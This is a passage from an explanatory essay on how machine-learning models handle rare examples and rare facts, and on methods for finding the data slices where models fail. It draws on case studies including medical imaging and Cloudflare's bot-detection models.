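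Other evidence can sometimes separate a valid rare example from a useless one, even though counts can't. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Carlini and colleagues that valid rare examples, unlike outliers, should get consistent predictions from different models and keep those predictions under small adversarial changes to the input. Li and colleagues warn that without such a distinction, methods for suppressing noise can discard the rare examples a model needs.

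### How common examples dominate training

Training usually minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. If category $k$ makes up a share $f_k$ of the training data and has an average loss of $L_k$, the objective is

$$L=\sum_k f_k L_k$$

Each training step changes the model in the direction that lowers this total, so a category affects the step in proportion to its share. In the Waterbirds dataset, lowering the average loss on the 3,498 images of land birds on land by 0.01 reduces the total as much as lowering the average loss on the 56 images of water birds on land by 0.62. A model that uses the background to identify the bird will be right about most of the training images and wrong about those 56, and correcting those errors would reduce the total only slightly.

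This matters less if the network is large enough to fit every training example, as many modern ones are, because it can then reduce every group's loss to nearly zero. But it may do so by memorising the 56 images individually while still relying on the background for new ones. Developers can also change the weights $f_k$, which is one of several remedies available with a general model.

In language models, common patterns can displace rare ones. Models tend to mix up rare facts with more popular ones (*RPDR*, 2026). Smith, Shock and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), when they asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics. The smaller models often invented references from familiar parts. Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), produced 236 references using only 62 first-author surnames, and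 "Smith" appeared under every topic. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, eight of which were the same book with different dates. These models may have been too small to store much else, so the result doesn't show how much the training objective contributed.

### Regularisation, compression and privacy

Some widely used techniques limit memorisation, deliberately or as a side effect, and this tends to harm rare groups most. Regularisation, for example, discourages unnecessary complexity in a model. Memorising an isolated example may add as much complexity as learning a pattern shared by 1,000 examples, but it corrects only one error instead of up to 1,000.

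Feldman estimated how much accuracy a method loses if it can raise the probability of the correct label on any single example by at most 50 percentage points. With ten labels, the loss is 1.5 points for a group with 50,000 training examples spread over 5,000 subpopulations. With the same number of subpopulations but only 10,000 examples, the loss is 3.5 points. With 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subpopulations, it is 3.1 points, so greater variety can increase the loss even in a large group.

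Experiments by Arpit and colleagues seem to contradict this. Some kinds of regularisation made their networks less able to fit random labels but did little harm to accuracy on real data. Feldman answers that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, so the regularisation had not stopped them from memorising what they needed.

Compression makes a trained model smaller, for example by removing some of its parameters, which leaves less room for isolated exceptions. Feldman reports that Hooker and colleagues found that, after compression, losses differed across groups and error rose most on atypical examples. Models that are small from the start show a similar pattern. The references from Llama 3.1 8B that Smith and colleagues could verify were mainly to the most famous papers, with a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter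 version.

Differential privacy limits memorisation by guaranteeing mathematically that no single person's data can change a model's behaviour by more than a set amount. In the version Feldman analyses, changing one training label can multiply the probability of any prediction by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, apart from a small allowance. A lower $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. Suppose that $\epsilon=1$ and that, without an example from the subpopulation, ten labels are equally likely. After one example, the model can give the right label at most $e/10$, or 27%, of the time. With two examples the limit rises to 74%, and with three it exceeds 100%, so it has no effect. The guarantee can therefore prevent accurate predictions for a subpopulation with one example while hardly restricting predictions for one with hundreds.

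The usual method of private training caps each example's gradient, which is its contribution to a training step, and adds random noise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found, in several image and language tasks, that this reduced accuracy most for underrepresented and complex groups. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) discusses earlier work that linked the damage to groups with larger gradients, which a cap shrinks the most. But a stricter cap doesn't always widen the accuracy gap between groups. According to *Privacy at a Price* (2024), it allows the same privacy with less noise, which can delay the harm.

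Feldman cites results by Papernot and colleagues in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. These overall figures don't show which people or kinds of input are affected. In a separate comparison by Carlini and colleagues, the examples that only the private model got wrong were outliers or atypical.

Restricting a model after training can have similar effects. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a way to stop a 70-billion-parameter language model from copying protected text by keeping its output close to that of a much smaller model. When the researchers loosened the restriction, the accuracy of biographies recovered quickly for frequently mentioned people but rose more slowly and levelled off lower for rarely mentioned ones, partly because the large model was itself unreliable about them.

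### Rare facts in language models

The Good–Turing estimate also applies to facts. If a tenth of the birthdays in a language model's training text appear only once, the text probably lacks about a tenth of the birthdays that similar text would mention. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls facts that occur exactly once "monofacts". Badhe and colleagues note that models asked about rare subjects frequently give fluent but false answers, so a missing fact often leads to an error rather than an "I don't know".

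Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made one of the first large measurements of this problem in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000.

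People given the relevant text did best on the rarer questions, so those questions were probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents had caused the higher accuracy. They extrapolated the trend across model sizes and estimated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people, or a strong specialised system, on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

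More recent measurements suggest that larger models help more than this forecast implied. Smith and colleagues scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. Across 16 models, the following formula explained about 60% of the variation in average scores:

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of academic works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. On these figures, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic ten times rarer.

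DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model Smith and colleagues tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million academic works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They estimate that a model would need roughly 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. Yet across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's scores had almost no correlation with how common the topic was, because it did well on nearly all of them. In the strongest models, the problem may therefore be becoming limited to the rarest topics. The study covers only English-language references and uses the number of academic works as a stand-in for training data, which the researchers couldn't inspect.

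A model may store a rare fact and still fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two of those questions reversed the fact, such as by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of which club the band first played at.

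Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the stored facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 points for rare ones, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. For this model, the gap in recall was much larger than the gap in storage. In small models such as Gemma3-4B, the storage gap was much larger. However, all of these facts come from Wikipedia, and page views are a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data. A fact that exists on one obscure web page may well not be stored at all.

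### Which causes a specialist could remove

In Feldman's Zipf example, unseen subpopulations account for 15 percentage points of error and unfitted singletons for up to 7. Specialists trained on the same 50,000 samples would still have no examples of the unseen subpopulations. They might recover some of the 7 points, but so might a general model large enough to fit all its training data.

Collecting 1,000 examples of a one-in-a-million category by random sampling takes about a billion inputs, while someone who knows where to search may need to check only a few thousand. Building a specialised model could give a team a reason to do that search, but a general model can train on the same examples. More ordinary data can also help. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that language models of the same size understood rare words better when trained on 100 million words instead of 10 million.

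Training separate models does more to reduce the dominance of common examples, though the result depends on how the team divides the data. In Waterbirds, a specialist for photographs taken on land would have 3,554 training images. The background could no longer mislead it, because every image would have the same kind of background. But only 56 of the images, or 1.6%, would show water birds, so the imbalance would be almost as severe as before. The specialist would also lose the 1,241 images taken on water, which show many more water birds. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the balance between bias and variance.

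Separate models also let a team use less regularisation or compression for a group that suffers from them. Feldman suggests adjusting these settings by group, which may not require separate models. The effect of privacy protection is harder to avoid, because Feldman's limit applies to every training method with the same privacy guarantee. A private specialist model could do better on single examples only if the team weakened the protection for people in that group.

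For language models, the case for specialised models depends on why general ones fail to recall rare facts. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more concepts than it has separate directions for, so the concepts overlap and the weaker signals of rare ones get lost. If that is right, a specialist that stored fewer facts might recall each more reliably. But the reasoning step that Calderon and colleagues tested already recovers many rare facts from a general model. Neither group trained a specialist for comparison.

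## Finding the slices where a model fails

A team can build a specialist only for a slice it knows about, and an aggregate metric can easily hide a failing slice, as with the medical questions in Welsh. If a slice makes up a share $f$ of the test set and the model's accuracy there is $d$ points lower than on the rest, the slice lowers overall accuracy by only $f\times d$ points. A slice with 2% of the inputs and a 40-point deficit lowers it by 0.8 points, which a team could mistake for noise.

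### Hidden stratification in medical images

Often nobody has labelled the failing slice. Hidden stratification means that a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of finding such subgroups in three collections of X-rays.

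In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test images accordingly. This takes a lot of work and misses any subgroup the expert didn't think of. In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is quicker but depends on the expert noticing it. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar images and compares the groups' error rates, and a person then works out what the images in each group have in common.

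Schema completion exposed weaknesses in a hip fracture detection model with an AUC of 0.994, where AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures and 90.0% of subtle ones. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total, but these figures imply that they were about 7 of the 12 fractures the model missed.

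The second collection, MURA, contains X-rays of limbs labelled only as normal or abnormal. A model trained on it had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images showing surgical hardware and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. Hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal images and degenerative disease in 43%, so the model did worse on the more common of the two subgroups. This was partly due to the original labels, which marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

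Error auditing produced the most worrying result, in a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs a model had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the usual treatment. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had apparently learned to detect the drain, so it did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

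Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tried a simple clustering algorithm, k-means, on the same models. It worked well for collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. For the limb X-rays, the two clusters contained similar shares of hardware and of degenerative disease, so an analyst would have learned little from them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They associate poor performance with few examples, inaccurate labels, subtle visual signs and misleading correlations. Only the first of these is about rarity, so a team that looks for weak slices by counting examples will miss some of them.

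### Searching recorded attributes

If a dataset records attributes such as a customer's country or age, a program can form slices from them and measure the model's accuracy on each. Slice Finder and SliceLine are two earlier tools that do this for data in tables. The main difficulty is the number of combinations. For 30 attributes with four possible values each, there are 259,840 slices defined by three attributes.

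Images rarely come with such records. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) use a multimodal language model to create them. The model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as pose, clutter and sharpness, and then tags every image. Tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 queries running at once.

HiBug2 then searches the combinations, starting with single attributes and adding one at a time. Adding an attribute can never increase the number of matching images, so once a slice has fewer than ten, the program can skip every narrower slice inside it. It can't skip slices based on accuracy in the same way, because accuracy can rise or fall as a slice gets narrower. For slices with four attributes, the search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

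The program flags a slice when the model scores more than 0.2 lower on it than overall. In a task with five kinds of bear, it flagged 1,086 slices for a small classifier, ResNet18, and 384 for BLIP, a model that links images and text. BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence. Chen and colleagues used the worst slices to choose about 500 extra training images for ResNet18, which raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. The same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the gain came from having more data.

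Hospitals have a related problem, because records of a patient's age or the scanner used may be missing when a model is in use. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that estimates such attributes from the image and corrects its estimates using a small set of images with true records. The largest accuracy gaps it found were between age groups in retinal photographs (18.2 points) and between body locations in pictures of skin lesions (50.3 points).

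Li and colleagues also gave the inferred attributes to five training methods on three datasets. Accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was the best method for chest X-rays, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. However, CAPRA can search only attributes that someone chose to record for the small set, so it wouldn't have found the problem with chest drains unless someone had thought to record them.

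### Searching learned representations

Other methods need no list of attributes. They use a neural network to turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs, and then look for regions where errors are common. *Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), does this in three steps.

First, Domino embeds the images with a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. It then clusters them by appearance, true label and the model's prediction together, so that a cluster might contain similar photographs that all received the same wrong answer. Formally, it chooses the clusters $S_j$ that maximise

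$$\ell=\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction. If $\gamma$ is zero, only appearance matters. A very high $\gamma$ groups images by type of mistake even if they have little else in common.

Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It takes the cluster's average embedding, subtracts the average embedding for the most common class in the cluster, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For a cluster of cars in snow, the subtraction should remove most of the part that represents "car" and leave something close to the embedding for "snow".

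Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice. They created these slices by making a subgroup rare, tying the class to a misleading attribute or corrupting a subgroup's labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, but still missed nearly two-thirds. In tests on everyday images, the phrase it ranked first to describe a slice was the correct name or a synonym for 35% of the rare slices.

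A newer method looks directly for images that are both similar and badly handled. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each image to its nearest neighbours and then solve

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i l_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j q_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i\le\alpha n,\quad 0\le w_i\le 1$$

Here $w_i$ is the degree to which image $i$ belongs to the slice, $l_i$ is the model's loss on that image, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is one of image $i$'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours images with high loss, and the second favours images with many links to each other. The limit $\alpha n$ caps the slice at a fixed share of the dataset.

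Yu and colleagues compared their method with Domino on 886 public settings from the Domino benchmark, using the ten images that each method ranked as most typical of its slice. For rare slices, 61% of their method's images belonged to the true weak slice, compared with 53% of Domino's. For misleading correlations, the figures were 47% and 36%. Their method also works for tasks other than classification. In driving scenes, it picked out night-time images, on which a detector scored 53.8% for pedestrians, compared with 71.4% overall.

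CB-SLICE, from Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the predicted class when changed, and clusters the misclassified images by the model's scores for those concepts. The table uses the same ten-image measure as before, and every method in it analyses the same kind of concept bottleneck model.

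| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% | 25% | 83% |
| CelebA (faces) | 64% | 40% | 84% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 86% | 50% | 91% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 41% | 50% | 100% |

These results somewhat overstate how well CB-SLICE works, because its concept labels included the attributes that define the failing groups, such as the background in Waterbirds. The concept list may not cover a weakness that nobody knows about yet. When it does, the explanations can be very specific. In Waterbirds, the model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain the errors. One failing slice consisted of land birds that the model had wrongly predicted to be medium-sized, a feature it associated with water birds.

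### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A cluster of images is of little use until someone works out what it represents. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this correctly. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot, on five kinds of object, including giraffes, trains and broccoli. Each of 15 computer science students saw 12 sets of 20 images, some from the two tools and some made up of randomly chosen errors. For each set, the student described a group of images on which the model seemed to do badly.

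The researchers then looked for new images that fitted each description, and found at least 15 images for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general. Of the descriptions from Domino's sets, 73% were correct, compared with 49% of those from PlaneSpot's sets and 35% of those from random errors. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The students were not specialists in the subject of the images, although everyday photographs require little special knowledge.

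A description that fitted the images well was no more likely to be correct. Students' descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two tools' image sets. Students also often disagreed about the same images. The three students who saw each of the tools' sets all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

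Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools mislead people because they look for errors. Suppose a dataset contains 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences and the model misses 60 of them, or 30%, the same rate as for giraffes in general. A tool may group 20 of the 60 missed photographs into a slice. Everyone who looks at the slice will see a model that always fails on giraffes behind fences, because the tool has left out the 140 photographs the model got right. A team might then collect more such photographs, or build a specialist for them, without good reason.

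The same doubt applies to the chest X-ray slice that Yu and colleagues found among ill patients. The images sampled from the slice were all frontal views, and the model was right on 31.5% of the slice, compared with 45.5% of ill patients overall. This doesn't mean the model does worse on frontal views in general.

The remedy is to gather new examples that fit the description, whether or not the model gets them wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as a slicing function, which is a rule or program that decides whether an input belongs to a slice. Experts can also write slicing functions by hand. Across 26 known slices in four text datasets, the method confirmed all seven on which the tested model was significantly worse and wrongly flagged one other. Sorting 6,000 online comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice, compared with an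 estimated $432 for human workers, so a team has little reason to skip this check before acting on a description.

### False discoveries among thousands of slices

A program that tests thousands of slices will find some that look bad by chance. HiBug2 accepts slices with as few as ten images. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 78% on every slice. HiBug2 will flag a ten-image slice if the model gets five or fewer right, which will happen about 4.8% of the time. About 480 out of 10,000 such slices would therefore look like serious weaknesses even though none is.

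With 40 images in each slice, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.3%, or 30 among 10,000 slices. But a higher minimum size would also exclude the rarest slices, which are often the ones a team most wants to find. Slices also overlap, so a few chance errors can make dozens of related slices look bad at once.

HiBug2 flagged 11,357 slices for the smallest of four models that locate people's joints in images, but that count doesn't show how many slices reflect real weaknesses. The gains from the extra training images suggest that many of the worst slices do, but don't identify which ones.

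The Bonferroni correction, a standard precaution, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 slices at 5%, the threshold for each slice would have to be 0.0005%. A ten-image slice could then be flagged only if the model got all ten images wrong. Checking the flagged slices on new data is usually more practical. Of the 480 false alarms, only about 23 would look equally bad on ten new images each.

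*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each contained, which depends partly on the equipment and image processing. To check whether differences in performance between these groups could be due to chance, it also divided the images at random into groups with the same sizes and the same mix of healthy and ill patients. AUC varied more between the detail-based groups than between the random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much. The grouping as a whole therefore captured something real, although this doesn't confirm the result for any single group.

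Their most striking result is for fluid around the lungs in one American dataset, where the worst group had an AUC of 0.645, while no group defined by age, sex or camera view scored below 0.824. However, the 0.645 matches the result for a mixed group made by merging every cluster with fewer than ten images. Those images may have little in common except being unusual, which would make it hard to design a specialist model for them. A fallback, such as asking a radiologist, might suit them better.

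### What happens when a team repairs one slice

Even a list of real weak slices may overstate the number of separate problems. Chen and colleagues tested this with ResNet18, which correctly classified only half of the images of white, sitting teddy bears. They trained it further on 20 new images of these bears and measured its accuracy on three kinds of data.

| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
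| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Weak slices that share one of these attributes | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Weak slices that share neither | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The repair also helped the overlapping slices a little, and Chen and colleagues conclude that error slices are not distinct bugs. Several slices may fail for the same reason, such as the model's heavy reliance on colour. A team that built a specialist for each of the 1,086 slices flagged for ResNet18 would solve many of the same problems repeatedly. It would do better to repair one slice, measure the others again and consider a specialist only for those still weak.

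The third row of the table, by contrast, gives some support for separate models. The repair lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on slices unrelated to white or sitting bears, probably because the model fitted the 20 new images too closely. A separate model for those bears would have left accuracy on the unrelated slices unchanged, but it would also have given up the small gain on overlapping slices. The evidence is weak because both effects come from a single slice and a single model, and the drop might have been smaller if the researchers had mixed some of the original training images with the new ones.

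## What domain experts contribute to the choice of slices

A search can turn up hundreds of weak slices, and someone has to decide which, if any, should have their own models. Casado and Bornstein would leave this to domain experts, people who know the system's subject in detail. They give these experts little guidance, beyond saying that a good slice looks the same across customers and is easy to reason about.

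### What a slice needs

A slice needs five properties before a separate model makes sense. The system must be able to recognise the slice's inputs at run time, before the right answer is available. Those inputs must be similar enough for one model to learn them, numerous enough to train and test it, and different enough from other inputs to need different treatment. The slice must also be fairly stable over time.

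Cloudflare filters traffic for millions of websites. Its bot detection model scores each request by how likely it is that a person sent it. The model did badly on native mobile apps, which run outside a web browser, and Shah and Tatoris explain in *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots* why it did worse on these apps than on browsers.

Engineers could identify why the mobile traffic was different. Desktop traffic looks much the same whichever website it is going to, but each mobile app has its own purpose and set of commands. This also makes the mobile slice less uniform than it sounds, since a food delivery app and a banking app may have little in common.

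Recognising the slice was difficult because some bots pretend to be mobile apps. Cloudflare's engineers read the source code of mobile operating systems and popular software libraries to learn how genuine apps behave. They also asked customers what was typical of their apps.

Small errors in recognising which inputs belong to a slice can cancel out the benefit of a specialist. Suppose a slice makes up 1% of inputs, and the specialist's error rate is 20 percentage points lower than the general model's on that slice but 30 points higher on everything else. If a rule sends the specialist 90% of the slice and 1% of other inputs, then out of 100,000 inputs the specialist removes 180 errors and adds 297.

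The slice had plenty of traffic but few labelled examples of human users. Mobile devices accounted for more than 54% of the traffic on Cloudflare's network, but the best examples of human visitors came from people who had solved a browser challenge or a CAPTCHA, which many native apps can't display. Someone who knows how CAPTCHAs work can explain this gap and look for examples elsewhere, which a clustering program can't do because the missing requests aren't in its data.

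A team also needs about 140 labelled test inputs from a slice to measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. A random test set usually contains fewer than that from a rare slice.

An expert may also be able to judge whether a slice will last. For example, native apps are likely to keep running outside the browser for years, while the quirks of one app version may disappear with the next update.

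Cloudflare added the new examples to the training data of its main model instead of building a separate model for mobile apps. For one food delivery company, the share of genuine Android requests that the model mistook for bots fell to 0.0%. For unusual mobile traffic at another company, the share fell from between 28.7% and 40.7% to nearly zero. Shah and Tatoris picked these two customers as examples and don't report how many bots the new model missed, but the experts' knowledge was evidently useful without a specialised model.

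### The story of Cloudflare's six or seven models

Casado and Bornstein's most detailed example of dividing a problem also comes from Cloudflare. An unnamed engineer there described searching a massive set of log files for non-human visitors to millions of websites. Treating this as one task didn't work well at scale, because "bot" covered hundreds of subtypes that behaved differently, such as search crawlers, data scrapers and port scanners (programs that look for open connections on a computer).

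The engineers used clustering and tried several levels of detail. They ended up with six or seven categories of bot and trained a supervised model for each. According to Casado and Bornstein, these models were protecting a meaningful portion of the internet in real time, with profit margins like those of ordinary software. The essay doesn't name the categories or give any error rates.

Cloudflare (2020) gave a seemingly different account of its system in May 2020, three months before the essay appeared. The system combined scores from five detection methods into one. Machine learning made most of the decisions. Several models scored every request, but only the active one affected the final score. The others ran in shadow mode, in which engineers record a model's scores without acting on them.

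Cloudflare's *Machine Learning models* lists nine versions of the scoring model, from early 2019 to mid-2025. Many of the release notes name a weak slice. Version 4 improved scores for iOS devices, version 6 for native Android apps, and version 8 for residential proxies, which are home internet connections that attackers use to disguise their traffic. Cloudflare was therefore using the main alternative to specialised models, which is to improve one general model on the inputs it handles badly. In November 2025, when Cloudflare explained a large outage, it again described a single model that scores every request.

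Both accounts may still be accurate. The engineer can't have been counting versions, because only three existed by August 2020. The engineer may have meant some of the models in shadow mode, a separate system for analysing logs, or a design that was later dropped. Cloudflare's published descriptions of the scoring system don't include a set of supervised models divided by type of bot. The story is therefore weak evidence for componentizing.

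Cloudflare divides the work by detection method. Its *Bot detection engines* explains that simple bots match known signatures, while sophisticated ones require machine learning and behavioural analysis. For the simple bots, experts put their knowledge into rules that needed no training. In 2020, hundreds of these rules identified about 15% of global traffic as bots. Running them all took under 20 microseconds, while a single model could take nearly 50.

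### Per-customer models and continuous retraining

In September 2025 Cloudflare announced custom models for every customer of its bot management service, which seems to go against the advice to build models around global slices. Cloudflare's *Building unique, per-customer defenses against advanced bot threats in the AI era* (2025) argues that the newest scrapers can look ordinary among trillions of requests but unusual on a particular website. For example, on a gaming site where most players send rapid bursts of commands, a visitor who slowly copies the whole leaderboard stands out. On a shopping site, a visitor might stand out by opening every product page in alphabetical order and never using the basket.

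Each model learns what normal traffic looks like on one site and flags departures from it. Cloudflare doesn't use one customer's data to train another customer's model. This anomaly detection doesn't need examples labelled as bots, which probably makes it practical to run so many models. Cloudflare had already been analysing normal behaviour on individual sites since 2019. The per-customer models supplement the global model.

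Cloudflare reported that its new scraping detections flagged 138 million requests in 24 hours on five test sites. It also reported that the existing score would have missed 34% of the requests the new detections flagged, or about 47 million if that share applied to the five sites. Cloudflare gave no false-positive rate, so some of the extra requests may have come from real visitors. By August 2026, Cloudflare's *Scraping detections* listed detections that work on individual sites.

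In August 2026, Cloudflare replaced the numbered versions of its main model with a system that retrains continuously on live traffic, which Pope describes in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*. Each new version first runs in shadow mode alongside the current one, and Cloudflare doesn't activate it if it would give real people worse scores. The launch did not include two planned parts, short-lived rules that the system writes for specific attacks and learning from customers' corrections. Pope says that updates must at least match their predecessors on precision (the share of flagged requests that are bots) and recall (the share of bots that the system flags), but gives no figures for either.

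These changes leave Cloudflare with one global supervised model, many models of normal behaviour on individual sites, and a large set of rules. Experts still write some of the rules by hand, and Cloudflare's analysts added 50 between June and September 2025.

### Slicing functions as a record of expertise

A slice can be obvious to an expert and still hard to describe to a computer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Slice-based Learning*, give the example of images that contain "a yellow light at dusk". They ask the developer to write a slicing function for each slice, which returns 1 if an input seems to belong and 0 if it doesn't:

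$$\lambda_i:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs and $\lambda_i$ is the rule for slice $i$. In the paper's main example, a developer notices that a self-driving car isn't detecting cyclists at night and writes two short rules. The first uses an image's brightness to classify it as night or day. The second runs an existing bicycle detector. If both rules return 1, the image probably shows a cyclist at night.

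Both rules make mistakes. A tunnel at noon may count as night, and a brightly lit street at midnight may count as day. The second rule also accepts bicycles without riders. More seriously, the existing detector may do badly in the dark and so leave out the cyclists who are hardest to see.

Even so, imprecise rules can save a lot of work. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 images were taken at night and 200 of those show cyclists. If the brightness rule is perfect, and the bicycle detector finds 70% of the night-time cyclists and wrongly flags 1% of the other night images, the two rules together select 338 images, of which 140 show cyclists. The developer then has 338 images to check by hand instead of 100,000. But the 60 cyclists the detector missed may differ from the ones it found, so the developer should also check a random sample of the night images that the rules rejected.

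Written rules have other advantages over an expert's memory. Colleagues can read and correct them, and a program can apply them to new data each time the team trains a model. Rules can also overlap, so a cyclist at night can belong to both the cyclist slice and the night slice.

A slicing function may not work at run time, however. The bicycle detector might be too slow for a moving car, and other rules may depend on private records that the deployed system can't see. Chen, Wu and colleagues use the rules only in training, where the network learns to recognise the slices itself. A team that builds separate models needs another way to route inputs. Otherwise it can measure a slice during development but can't send those inputs to a specialised model once the system is deployed.

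Cloudflare's rules similarly preserve expertise, although they label requests as bots rather than assign them to slices. Lowder, Mitchell and Martinetti, in *Improved Bot Management flexibility and visibility with new high-precision heuristics*, explain that rules underpin every model their team uses, both as a source of correct labels and as a baseline for judging the models. However, if a rule is wrong about some kind of visitor, a model trained on its labels will learn the same mistake, and a test that uses labels from that rule won't reveal it.

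### Categories drawn by people and by clustering

Researchers can test expert categories more directly with language models, because they can divide the same text by source, by topic or by clustering and compare the resulting models.

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) divided text into eight domains by source, such as court opinions or Reddit comments. They replaced one type of layer throughout a language model with eight parallel versions, one for each domain, and all domains shared the remaining layers. During training, each document went through the version for its domain.

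The measure was perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 14 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely words. The table compares a general model with the domain's own specialist and with a weighted mixture of all eight specialists.

| Domain | General model | Own specialist | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
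| News sentences | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Computer science papers | 13.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| Court opinions | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Medical papers | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Web pages | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| News articles | 12.5 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| Reddit comments | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Product reviews | 14.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Average | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

Specialists helped most with computer science papers and product reviews. They did worse than the general model on web pages, news articles and Reddit comments, which are varied and overlap with other domains. The mixture weighted each specialist by how well it had predicted the text so far and by an estimate from a small sample of the same domain. For Reddit text, it gave about 80% of the weight to the Reddit specialist, 11% to the web page specialist and 8% to the news specialist. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that a fixed division into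 domains was "too rigid".

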